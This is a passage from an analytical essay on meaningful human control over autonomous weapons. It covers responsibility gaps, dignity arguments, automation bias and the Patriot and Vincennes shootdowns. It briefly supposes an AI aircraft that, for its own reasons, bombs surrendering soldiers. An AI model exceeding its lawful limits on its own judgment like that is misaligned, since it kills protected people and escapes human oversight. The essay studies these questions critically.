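Lawyers dispute when an attack begins. The report argues that it begins when the user activates the weapon, because from then on anything in the area that fits the target description is in danger, even if the weapon has not yet detected it. On this view, if a munition circles for six hours, the attack lasts six hours, and the user needs reasonable certainty about that whole period at the start.

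### Four weapons

Suppose an army buries an anti-vehicle mine under an open country road, where it will stay live for months and explode under anything heavy enough. A pilot identifies an enemy aircraft and fires a heat-seeking missile that nobody can recall. An artillery unit launches a loitering munition that dives on the first armoured vehicle its camera recognises. The munition has no radio link, but it is confined to one square kilometre of farmland that a reconnaissance drone has just filmed, and it shuts down after ten minutes. The unit then launches an identical munition that can search 100 square kilometres, including villages, for six hours.

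Horowitz and Scharre discuss missiles that cannot be recalled, and Boulanin and colleagues discuss mines. The other verdicts in this table come from applying each account's conditions to the case.

| Weapon | Horowitz and Scharre | Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Boulanin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine on an open road | Fails: those who lay it cannot know who will drive there | Fails if the army wants to spare civilians, may pass if it does not care | Fails: no barrier, time limit or supervision |
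| Heat-seeking missile | Passes | Passes because of the pilot's checks | Passes: a person chose the target |
| Munition, 1 km², 10 minutes | Passes if the crew is trained and the footage is recent | Depends on what the software responds to | Probably passes against vehicles, not against people |
| Munition, 100 km², 6 hours | Depends on what the commander knows about the area | Depends on the software, which faces a much harder task | Fails without supervision |

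The mine shows that the accounts differ about what control is for. Its fuse responds to weight and would go off under a school bus, which is the same problem as in the snow example. An army that meant to stop only tanks has therefore lost control of the result. But if the army wanted to destroy whatever used the road, the mine tracks the army's reasons perfectly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can accept this because they want to establish who is answerable. Boulanin and colleagues say the user must be able to limit the effects as the law requires, so the mine fails their test even if the army is indifferent to civilians.

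A fence around the mine would help on every account of meaningful control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow designers to arrange a system's surroundings so that it is never in a situation it cannot handle, as separate lanes would do for self-driving cars. But the fence has to last as long as the mine. Boulanin and colleagues note that fences and warning signs did not protect civilians well enough from anti-personnel mines, which a treaty banned in 1997.

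A heat-seeking missile is almost as crude as a mine, since it would follow an airliner's engines just as well as its intended target. Human control over it is still meaningful because a person checks what is in front of it just before firing and the flight lasts only seconds.

Ten minutes is also short, but a car at 50 kilometres an hour can cover about eight kilometres in that time, so the crew needs to know about the roads leading into the square kilometre as well as have footage showing that it is empty. If they do, Horowitz and Scharre would probably accept even software that confuses tanks and tractors, as long as the crew knows about the flaw and knows there are no tractors nearby. Tracking depends more on the software, although an empty field can make up for some of its faults.

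The larger mission multiplies the area by 100 and the time by 36. If the risk of meeting something unexpected grows in proportion to both, it is 3,600 times as great. Horowitz and Scharre have no rule against this. A commander who sent the munition over open desert might know enough to justify it, but it is hard to see how anyone could with villages in the area. In a later brief, Scharre and Sayler (2016) wrote that new legal, ethical and safety questions arise from a weapon's freedom to select its own targets over a wide area. Article 36's rule against a series of attacks would not prohibit the munition, which destroys itself in its first attack, but the group's requirement for adequate information about the target area probably would.

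Better AI would affect the verdicts differently. Tracking doesn't directly depend on area or time, so software that could reliably recognise a tank, a surrender and a school bus anywhere in the 100 square kilometres might pass. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought the robots of 2018 would fail in such surroundings, but left open whether later ones could pass. Boulanin and colleagues expect the unpredictability to remain however capable the weapon is, because its user still won't know what it will find in the fifth hour. Some of the experts they consulted disagreed and attributed every limit to current technology. This is probably the most important disagreement between the accounts, since it determines whether rules written now should loosen as the software improves.

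### Vagueness, planning and old weapons

The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof writes in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that the concept caught on immediately even though "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice". Two governments could sign a promise of meaningful human control and then disagree about whether it permits the six-hour munition. They might also disagree about whether the promise adds anything to existing law. Horowitz and Scharre found that some people use the phrase for what existing law already requires, while others want a new rule that would outlaw a weapon without such control even if it complied with every existing rule.

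One reply is that law already uses vague standards, such as the ban on "excessive" harm to civilians. But armies and courts have had decades to work out what counts as excessive, and they have no such history with "meaningful". Another reply is to make the phrase more precise. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini acknowledge that even the phrase's supporters have not settled what it requires, and they try to specify it. Boulanin and colleagues recommend rules about particular types of weapon, how and where people may use them, and when someone must supervise. A soldier could follow such rules without resolving the philosophical question of what makes control meaningful.

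Ekelhof also objects that people in this debate look for control in the wrong place. In ICRC's *Autonomous weapons operationalizing meaningful human control* (2018), she asks whether even the pilot of a crewed aircraft has meaningful control. The pilot flies the plane and releases the bomb, but on a planned strike, lawyers, staff and commanders have usually chosen and approved the target, and the pilot may depend on sensors to find it. Most of the control therefore lies with the organisation, not with the person who releases the weapon. Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* makes a similar case with an imagined strike that kills six noncombatants. Afterwards the public asks only about the operator, and overlooks the designers and the campaign planner who authorised the weapon for that area.

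Mark Roorda, a defender of autonomous weapons, argues that NATO's targeting procedures can keep such a weapon under control even if nobody is involved at the moment of attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven respond to this argument. They agree that control does not require a person to decide just before each strike, but they doubt that following a procedure is enough. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who lists questions a general would have to weigh before deploying such a weapon. These include whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and whether the staff could switch it off at once. A general may approve the deployment without being able to answer these questions.

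Boulanin and colleagues respond more bluntly that human involvement at earlier stages cannot replace control at the point of use. The case of the scattered tanks supports this. Still, Ekelhof is right that much of the choice happens earlier, often in software such as Lavender. The broader definition of an autonomous weapon system that CSIS proposed would at least bring those earlier choices under the same rules. The best conclusion is that human control is needed at several points, including the point of use, even when the earlier stages have gone well.

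Another objection is that strict tests would rule out weapons nobody worries about. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics critical of autonomous weapons, proposed that a commander must have full awareness of the target area and a means to abort the attack rapidly. Horowitz and Scharre answered that catapult users lacked full awareness of where the stone would land and that sling users could not call a stone back. Almost no weapon in history has met this standard, so it cannot be used to identify what is new about autonomy.

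This is a good argument against demanding full awareness, and Article 36 asks only for "adequate" information. It is a weaker argument for accepting whatever armies already do, since many states have banned anti-personnel mines by treaty even though armies had long used them. The comparison also overlooks that someone who throws a stone has chosen the target and is uncertain only about hitting it, whereas the user of the six-hour munition is uncertain about what the target will be, because the munition searches for one itself.

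### Control or judgment

The United States avoids the word "control" and requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It argues that direct control of each shot is neither usual in war nor always the best way to carry out a commander's intent. There is good evidence for both points. In 2015, Horowitz and Scharre counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems like Phalanx that fire without a separate human decision for each target. Makers and users of Ukrainian drones report that the drones hit more often when software flies the final dive, so a pilot can gain control over the outcome by giving up control of the drone at the right moment.

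Supporters of "control" reply that "judgment" is too passive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote a UNIDIR author who agrees and finds "control" more precise. The two sides differ less in practice than in wording. Article 36 has treated "appropriate" human "judgement" as another name for the same or a similar idea. The US directive backs up its standard with realistic testing, training, limits on operating time and clear procedures for switching a weapon on and off, most of which would also count as control measures.

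Judgment, however, is something a person exercises at a particular moment, while control is power over what happens next. The person at the light bulb has power over every shot but exercises no judgment. A commander who studies the map, the weather and the intelligence before releasing the six-hour munition may exercise excellent judgment, but has no power over it after release. The US standard could allow that launch if the judgment was appropriate to the circumstances. Under Boulanin and colleagues' standard, the commander would also need good reason, at the moment of release, to be confident about all six hours.

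## Must a human make the decision to kill?

Suppose a commander does have good reason to be confident about all six hours, because in trials the munition has attacked the wrong targets less often than soldiers do. Many philosophers, lawyers and campaigners would still want a person to make each decision to kill. Some say that a machine cannot apply the laws of war, or that nobody could fairly be held responsible for what it did. Others say that being killed by a machine's decision is an indignity, or that a machine cannot act for moral reasons.

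### Can a machine apply the law?

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) makes the legal argument, which has three premises:

1. An attack is lawful only if it meets the rules of distinction and proportionality.
2. Applying these rules takes an understanding of people's intentions and circumstances.
3. Machines lack that understanding.

A machine therefore cannot lawfully decide to attack. For example, a frightened civilian and a threatening fighter may behave alike, so a soldier has to work out what each intends.

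The philosopher Robert Sparrow gives harder cases in *Robots and respect* (2016). He points out that men in many war zones carry guns as a matter of honour, so carrying a rifle does not make someone a fighter. An old tank may be standing in a playground. A warship holed below the waterline, with its whole crew working to keep it afloat, may look the same on radar as one that is ready to fight. Proportionality is harder still to judge. The permissible number of civilian deaths depends on what destroying the target would achieve, whether another chance will come and what other means are available, and a camera pointed at the target shows none of this.

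The third premise is a claim about technology. Sparrow thought in 2016 that a computer would need human-level general intelligence to make such judgments. AI systems can now reason about unfamiliar situations in ordinary language, so his condition is less reassuring than it was. Only tests can show whether an AI system could make these judgments through a drone's camera, in bad light, with people trying to fool it, and the answer may change from year to year.

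Sparrow rejects the claim that autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate. There are few civilians in submarine warfare, and tanks, artillery and combat aircraft have distinctive shapes and heat signatures. He grants that existing systems can reliably tell military from civilian equipment in such settings. Even there, it remains difficult for them to recognise when soldiers are surrendering or injured. Soldiers could carry a "surrender beacon", but those who are unconscious could not switch it on.

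A weapon might instead refer hard cases to a person. Sparrow objects that recognising a hard moral question takes the same judgment as answering it. This seems too strong, since a driver can see that a junction is confusing without knowing who has right of way. But the weapon would not refer cases where it assigned high confidence to a wrong answer, and it would need a radio link to refer any case.

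Asaro (2012) argues in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* that the law implicitly requires human judgment, however good the machine is. On his reading, a person must determine that lethal force is legitimate "in each and every case". But a commander who launches an autonomous weapon has also judged that force is legitimate. Asaro's argument therefore works only if the law requires a new judgment for each target, which depends on the unsettled question of where one attack ends and the next begins.

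### Who answers for the machine?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" for cases in which no person is responsible for what a machine does, because the machine adapts to its surroundings and nobody can fully predict it. Sparrow applied the idea to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an aircraft, directed by an advanced AI, that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI understood the situation and did not malfunction. It had reasons for the bombing, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human who did the same would be charged with a war crime.

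Sparrow's main premise is that a just war requires someone who can fairly be held responsible for each death. Without such a person, he writes, we treat our enemies "like vermin". He then considers three candidates:

- **The programmers** may have warned the buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. And if it learns from experience, it will make choices they could neither control nor predict.
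- **The commander** is responsible when an artillery shell lands in the wrong place. But a shell does not choose its target, and the more a machine truly chooses, the less fair it is to blame the officer who sent it.
- **The machine** cannot be punished unless it can suffer in a way that would move us to sympathy. A machine that could would be a moral person, and sending it into battle would be no better than sending a soldier.

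Since none of them can fairly be blamed, Sparrow concludes that using the weapon would be wrong. His argument is about future machines. He compares the autonomous weapons of 2007 to other long-range weapons that may go astray, so a commander who launches a Harpy would still be responsible for what it hits.

Sparrow likens autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but are too immature to be blamed for them. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015) uses the same comparison against him. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in Uganda and armed them, and nobody doubts that Kony is responsible for the killings they carried out. Handing a weapon to someone unfit to use it is negligent, even if they were nearly fit. This argument is convincing when the commander knows the machine's weaknesses, but less so if the machine passed every test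 and nobody had reason to expect a massacre.

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders answer for subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. Asaro fears that autonomous weapons would undermine this doctrine. A machine has no guilty mind, so strictly speaking it commits no crime for the commander to answer for. States could instead make whoever authorises the weapon liable for what it does. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance. Volunteering would remove some of the unfairness that worried Sparrow, but it is debatable whether agreeing to take responsibility can make someone blameworthy for an act they could not foresee.

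Simpson and Müller reply, more radically, that sometimes nobody is to blame, and that this can be acceptable. Engineers build a bridge to a "tolerance level", the degree of reliability that is morally required given the costs and benefits. If a once-in-300-years flood destroys the bridge and people die, no one is at fault. Similarly, it might be permissible to use a weapon that attacked one non-combatant for every 100 combatants.

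However, people who cross a bridge accept its risks and benefit from it, whereas civilians in a war zone have not agreed to the risks they face. Simpson and Müller therefore ask when it is fair to impose a risk on someone. They imagine 20 million people who each face a small risk of death, and compare policies that would reduce it.

| Policy | Risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
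| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but it multiplies the risk to a million people by five, and nobody could justify that to them. Policy G is unequal too, but everyone is safer than they were at the start. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons can be like G, with the attacker's soldiers escaping the risk altogether and the enemy's civilians facing less of it than before. The weapons pass this test if the civilians' risk of unjust death from a force that includes them (r2) is lower than their risk from an all-human force (r1) and as low as the technology allows.

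Sparrow (2016) calls this kind of comparison the wrong standard. Soldiers who deliberately or negligently kill two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse themselves by pointing out that others kill three. But Simpson and Müller are concerned with errors that remain after everyone has taken all reasonable care, and no army has ever eliminated those.

A bigger weakness is that r1 assumes the same war would happen anyway. Simpson and Müller admit that such weapons may make governments more willing to fight. If the error rate per strike halves but an army strikes three times as often, the number of wrongful attacks rises by 50%.

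### Is death by machine an indignity?

The dignity argument starts from the right to life, which others may override only in limited circumstances. Before killing a person, someone must therefore consider whether those circumstances exist. A machine cannot do this, because it has no grasp of what a life is worth. So letting a machine decide does the victim a separate wrong, even if they were a lawful target whom a soldier would also have shot. Asaro infers a duty not to delegate the decision to kill to an automated process. Heyns called for national moratoria on lethal autonomous robots in his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013), arguing in part that robots should not have the power of life and death over people. When he presented the report to the UN Human Rights Council, he said that machines "lack morality and mortality", according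 to JURIST's *UN rights expert calls for ban on lethal autonomous robotics* (2013).

One objection is that artillery and bombs are no better than autonomous weapons. An officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away rarely knows who is there, and a mine kills whoever steps on it. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), a response to Sparrow, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves call the moral difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones illusory.

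Sparrow anticipated this objection. He draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that whatever we intentionally do to people, even in war, we must do to them as persons and not merely as parts of a situation. If the machine is the killer, this relationship between persons is missing, because nobody has decided that this particular person should die. If the machine is only a tool, the commander is the killer, just as the missile officer is. Sparrow concedes that at least some of the weapons under development in 2016 would probably have no agency of their own and so count as tools.

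Sparrow then appeals to convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes no suffering, yet it is a war crime because it expresses contempt, and societies differ over what counts as mutilation. He argues that because polls show strong hostility to robots that kill people, using them now expresses contempt for their targets. Simpson and Müller reply that people get used to new technology, as shoppers did with self-checkout terminals, and that hardly anyone now thinks artillery is more disrespectful than fighting face to face. Sparrow counters with chemical weapons, which many people once considered legitimate and which states outlawed after long argument. Conventions can change in either direction, so on this version of the argument a ban would be partly a choice about which convention to have.

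The argument also applies beyond autonomous weapons. If it is wrong to kill someone without considering them as a person, then the officer who spent 20 seconds on a name from Lavender's list may have committed the same wrong.

### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Bradley Strawser set out to find objections that no improvement in technology could remove. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) reconstructs the first, which argues that a machine cannot exercise moral judgment because that would require reducing it to a list of rules, which is impossible. The philosopher John McDowell, for example, held that any code of conduct, however subtle, will eventually give an answer that strikes us as wrong. *Should we stop killer robots?* replies that a machine can learn from large numbers of examples without written rules. This reply has held up, because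 most AI systems now work that way.

Their other objection grants that a machine might always pick the right target:

1. It is morally objectionable to kill someone, even a lawful target, unless one does so for the right reasons.
2. A machine does not act for reasons at all, even if it does what a good soldier would do.
3. So there is a moral objection to letting a machine decide to kill, however well it chooses.

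They support the first premise with the case of a racist soldier who joins up because he wants to kill people of a certain ethnicity, but who obeys every order and every law of war. Most people would still be uneasy about sending him to war. A machine has no hatred, but it also lacks the reasons that would make its killing justified.

Philosophical Disquisitions tests this with a hypothetical comparison between a conscientious but slow soldier who picks a morally inappropriate target 20 percent of the time and a machine with no moral understanding that does so 5 percent of the time. It is hard to tell the people who would be hit by mistake that the soldier's reasons matter more than the machine's lower error rate. Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, adds that soldiers do not always act ideally.

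Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accept much of this. They hold that their objection always counts against the machine but that other considerations can outweigh it, for instance if the machine makes far fewer errors. They also accept the odd consequence that a mine able to tell soldiers from civilians would face an objection that an ordinary mine does not, because only the first chooses whom to kill. They would still consider it an improvement in sparing civilians. If better targeting can make up for a mine's lack of reasons, it can presumably make up for a drone's.

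### The case for letting the machine decide

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that machines could obey the laws of war better than people do. Sparrow (2016) summarises his reasons. A robot does not need to protect itself, so designers can make it take risks to confirm a target where a soldier might shoot first. It feels no fear or anger and need not share human biases. It could also have better sensors and combine information from many sources faster. Arkin wants to build in an "ethical governor", software that would make the weapon follow the rules.

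Arkin compares machines with the average soldier, and the record of human conduct in war is poor. His main evidence is a 2006 study of American troops in Iraq by the US Army Surgeon General's office. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* uses the word "staggering" for both the number of war crimes that troops admitted to or had seen and not reported, and their ignorance of what a war crime is. The study shows how badly soldiers can behave despite their training, but it is not evidence that a machine would do better in the same conditions.

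If a machine did do better, there would be a strong case that armies must use it. The legal duty to take precautions already supports this. Banning a more accurate weapon would mean that some civilians die who would otherwise have lived. Blog of the APA's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) therefore argues that the case for a ban has to outweigh strong moral reasons in favour of the technology. The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh goes further. He writes that we have to take people as we find them, "biases and all", but could build robots to administer and enforce the law without bias, so he thinks the rule of law itself requires us to use them.

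In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former American platoon leader, describes how he made an honest mistake. In August 2009 his Rangers were 20 hours into a firefight in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they fired at the wrong location. One Ranger was shot, and a ricochet nearly blinded another. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

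He thinks AI that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but concludes that letting the machine make the decision would be a mistake. He writes that AI "computes; it does not judge," and that close combat on the ground takes judgment, though autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean.

The incident supports only part of this conclusion. Ramos had judgment, experience and excellent soldiers, and he still made the wrong decision because every report agreed. A machine given the same reports would probably have fired too, though one with better sensors might not have. His account is stronger on responsibility, since everyone knew within minutes who had made the decision. It also raises an option missing from Arkin's comparison, in which a person decides with a machine's help. The duty to use the more accurate weapon favours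 full autonomy only if the machine alone does better than a person and a machine together.

A machine's lack of emotion can also be a disadvantage. *Crimes of Dispassion* argues that autonomous weapons dehumanise both their users and their targets, and erode moral restraint by making killing more routine. Fear and anger lead to some atrocities, but armies have carried out others calmly and under orders, and in those cases a machine would lack the pity that might make a soldier hesitate.

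### A machine that makes fewer mistakes

Suppose the machine in the example above exists and picks the wrong target in 5 of 100 attacks, while soldiers would do so in 20. The legal argument then fails wherever the trials were realistic, leaving only Asaro's claim that the law requires a human judgment each time.

Sparrow's responsibility argument still holds, because he never based it on the weapons being unreliable. He notes that a child sent to kill someone may be more reliable than a bomb dropped from a great height. Somebody still has to answer for the 5 wrongful attacks. But legislators could solve much of this problem by deciding in advance who is liable, without putting a person in charge of each shot.

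The dignity and moral-reasons arguments also still apply, since they concern how the decision is made rather than how often it is wrong. But keeping the decision with soldiers would mean 15 more wrongful attacks in every 100, and anyone who thinks the machine is forbidden outright has to defend accepting them. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser allow that a difference of this kind could outweigh their objection.

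That calculation is about people who should not have been attacked. A soldier who is a lawful target gains little from the machine's accuracy, which may only make it more likely to hit him. If death by a machine's decision is an indignity, he suffers it and gets nothing in return. The dignity argument is therefore strongest when applied to enemy soldiers, although campaigners usually talk about civilians. It does not apply to a gun that shoots down missiles.

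The numbers would also change if a person reviewed the machine's choices and caught some of the 5 errors without blocking too many correct attacks, which is possible only if the reviewer can tell when the machine is wrong. Human approval would then save lives, with no need to trade accuracy for dignity.

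## Does a person who approves each strike control it?

A reviewer can stop a machine's mistake only by noticing it and refusing to approve the strike. American crews could have refused in 1988, when they shot down a civilian aircraft after misreading correct data from their system. They could also have refused in 2003, when they shot down allied aircraft because they believed software that was wrong.

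### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it or despite contrary evidence. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe two kinds of error it causes. An officer makes an error of commission by approving an attack on a tractor because software labelled it a tank, and an error of omission by overlooking a school because the software raised no alert.

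Good performance makes both more likely. A 2016 review, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), found that people made more of these errors when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Someone who has checked 200 nominations in a row and found no mistakes understandably expects none in the next. Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tested the company's Autopilot driving system in 2016 and wrote that he had become so comfortable that he drove past his exits while absorbed in emails and calls. Heavy workloads and short deadlines also make these errors more likely, because accepting the answer on the screen takes less effort than working out another.

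The opposite error is algorithm aversion, in which people follow their own judgment over a machine's advice despite evidence that the machine is more reliable. According to research summarised in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), people trust a system less after seeing it fail, even if it is usually right, and very self-confident people may reject good advice. Time pressure can also make this worse, because a person who cannot check the advice has to rely on what they already believe.

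### The Patriot batteries in 2003

Patriot is an American system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its crews shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reconstructs one of the shootdowns.

Shortly before 3 a.m. on 23 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their radar display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent the coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

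The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile mainly by its flight path. Its criteria covered such missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have, and the descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could not see the wider air picture.

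The crew did make a check, but it added little. The software already used the lack of a transponder reply as one of its criteria for identifying a hostile missile, so the crew were largely repeating its test.

The crew had about a minute to decide, according to the British board of inquiry. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives a figure of less than ten seconds, perhaps counting from a later moment. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused their training on identifying false alarms.

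Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, investigated both shootdowns for a general worried about crews' "absolute trust in automation". In the other case, the system had classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Hawley found that earlier tests had revealed such misclassifications, but crew training never covered them. The Army's board of inquiry criticised training by "rote drills" and called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything in the air had weakened.

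This doesn't mean the crews were reckless. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the men who shot down the Tornado had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within their rules. Hawley also warns against blaming the operators too much, since they did what the Army had taught them to do.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, noted that the Patriot system did not match the war it was used in. Its operating procedure was largely automatic, as it would need to be against a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days the batteries faced nine ballistic missiles and about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. Patriot wrongly shot down two of those aircraft, an error rate of about 0.005% of flights. But American batteries fired on only 11 targets in the whole war, so 18% of their engagements were against friendly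 aircraft. Software can therefore identify almost every aircraft correctly and still be wrong in a large share of the cases where it recommends firing. A crew that knows only the 0.005% error rate will trust those recommendations too much.

### The USS Vincennes in 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Seven minutes later, the cruiser shot down the airliner with two missiles, killing about 290 people.

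The ship's Aegis combat system recorded what its radar detected and what the crew's consoles displayed. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found that these recordings showed an airliner climbing steadily along a commercial route and transmitting the code its control tower had assigned. The crew, however, believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was diving at them.

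The mistake began when an operator picked up a transponder code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The code appeared only once and may have come from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas, because the operator had first set the range on the airfield and had to move it by hand to follow a target. Later, another operator reported several times that the aircraft was losing height, while his own console showed it climbing. The officer advising the captain on air threats, who testified that he "had no reason to doubt them," passed these reports on without looking at the readout in front of him.

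The captain could not easily have caught the error. His large screens could not show altitude, he was busy with the gunboats and a jammed gun, and he had less than a minute to make his final decision. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack that weekend. The investigation's medical team suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people under stress make what they see fit what they expect.

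The commanders who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist of Central Command thought that the last false report may have been pivotal. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted that it was decisive, because an unidentified aircraft was still flying straight at the ship and ignoring warnings. Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History* explains the error differently. It says the captain asked about the aircraft by a track number that the computer had since reassigned to a US Navy jet, which really was descending. A local airport's history page is weak evidence, but if it is right, a confusing design was partly to blame.

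Kahn et al.'s *What is Human in Judgment?* presents the Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion, in which Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its answer. But according to the investigation, nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and this was "still a matter for human judgment", so the crew had no recommendation to reject. They misread correct data because they already believed they were under attack, and having to approve a machine's strike would not have corrected that belief.

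After the Patriot shootdowns, the Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. That would have helped a crew whose software was wrong, provided they had time and other information. It would have changed little on the Vincennes, where people already had nearly all the control.

### Testing who follows bad advice

Horowitz and Kahn ran a survey experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including China, Russia, Japan and the United States. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, based on features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and either ten or seven seconds to look at it.

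In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and measured how often participants switched.

People who scored lowest on a combined measure of AI knowledge, familiarity and experience switched their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among people with middling scores and 16% among those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. People who got every practice round right switched 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

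However, the 20-25-16 pattern includes people who dropped a wrong answer after good advice, so not all of the switching is bias. The high end of the curve is also based on relatively few people, since about three-quarters of participants scored below 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. The experiment is better evidence that background affects reliance on AI than that a particular amount of knowledge makes someone a safe reviewer.

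In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of all rounds with AI advice, and the comparison group did so in 9%. When the advice was wrong, the adjusted rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the comparison group. Cadets also responded more to evidence of reliability, switching nearly twice as often when the adviser was well tested.

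The two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44% and 45% of rounds. These figures probably overstate aversion, because they seem to include people who were right from the start and had no reason to switch. The paper reports counting only cases in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer, and it counted 516. But 236 cadets doing five easy rounds each, with AI advice in 44% of them, would have received advice only about 519 times in total.

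The cadets' lower rate of automation bias is encouraging, but the study does not show that military training caused it. The cadets took the test three years after the comparison group, knew more about AI and were much better at the task. They got 77% correct in practice, while the comparison group got 52%, which is close to guessing. The difference in automation bias remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and AI background. However, the cadets were taking a 12-minute survey, with no gunboats to deal with and no lives at risk if they were wrong.

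### Two hundred targets a day

An example with invented numbers illustrates how workload affects human approval. Suppose software nominates 200 targets a day, and 20 of them are wrong. Reviewers catch 15% of the errors if they spend 20 seconds on each target, and 60% if they spend ten minutes. For simplicity, they never reject a correct target.

| Review | Total time | Errors caught | Wrong targets approved | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
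|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 20 | 10% |
| 20 seconds each | 67 minutes | 3 | 17 | 8.6% |
| 10 minutes each | 33 hours | 12 | 8 | 4.3% |

A person approves every strike in both reviews, so even the quick one would satisfy a rule that requires human authorisation, although it barely improves the list. One Israeli officer reported spending twenty seconds on each name in Gaza, though Kahn and colleagues think early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong.

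The longer review needs five people working eight-hour shifts. If the army has only one, that person has less than two and a half minutes per target, even if the rules require careful judgment. Control therefore depends partly on the number of nominations per reviewer, which the people who approve strikes usually don't set.

Better software could prevent more wrongful attacks than better reviewing. If 1% of the nominations were wrong, two wrong targets would pass even with no review, compared with eight after the ten-minute review in the example. Reviewers would probably become less watchful as errors became rarer, but fewer people would be wrongly attacked. That advantage would disappear if the army used the better software to nominate ten times as many targets.

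### Making approval more than a signature

The most direct way to prevent overload is to cap the number of targets the software nominates. At ten minutes each, a reviewer can handle 48 targets in eight hours, so the software would have to stop there or the army would have to add reviewers. A commander may object that this leaves lawful targets untouched while the enemy keeps fighting. A cap is easier to accept for planned strikes on buildings than for missile defence, where the enemy decides how many missiles arrive and when. It doesn't guarantee that reviewers use the time, and it would not have saved the Tornado, because the people who shot it down had a single urgent decision to make.

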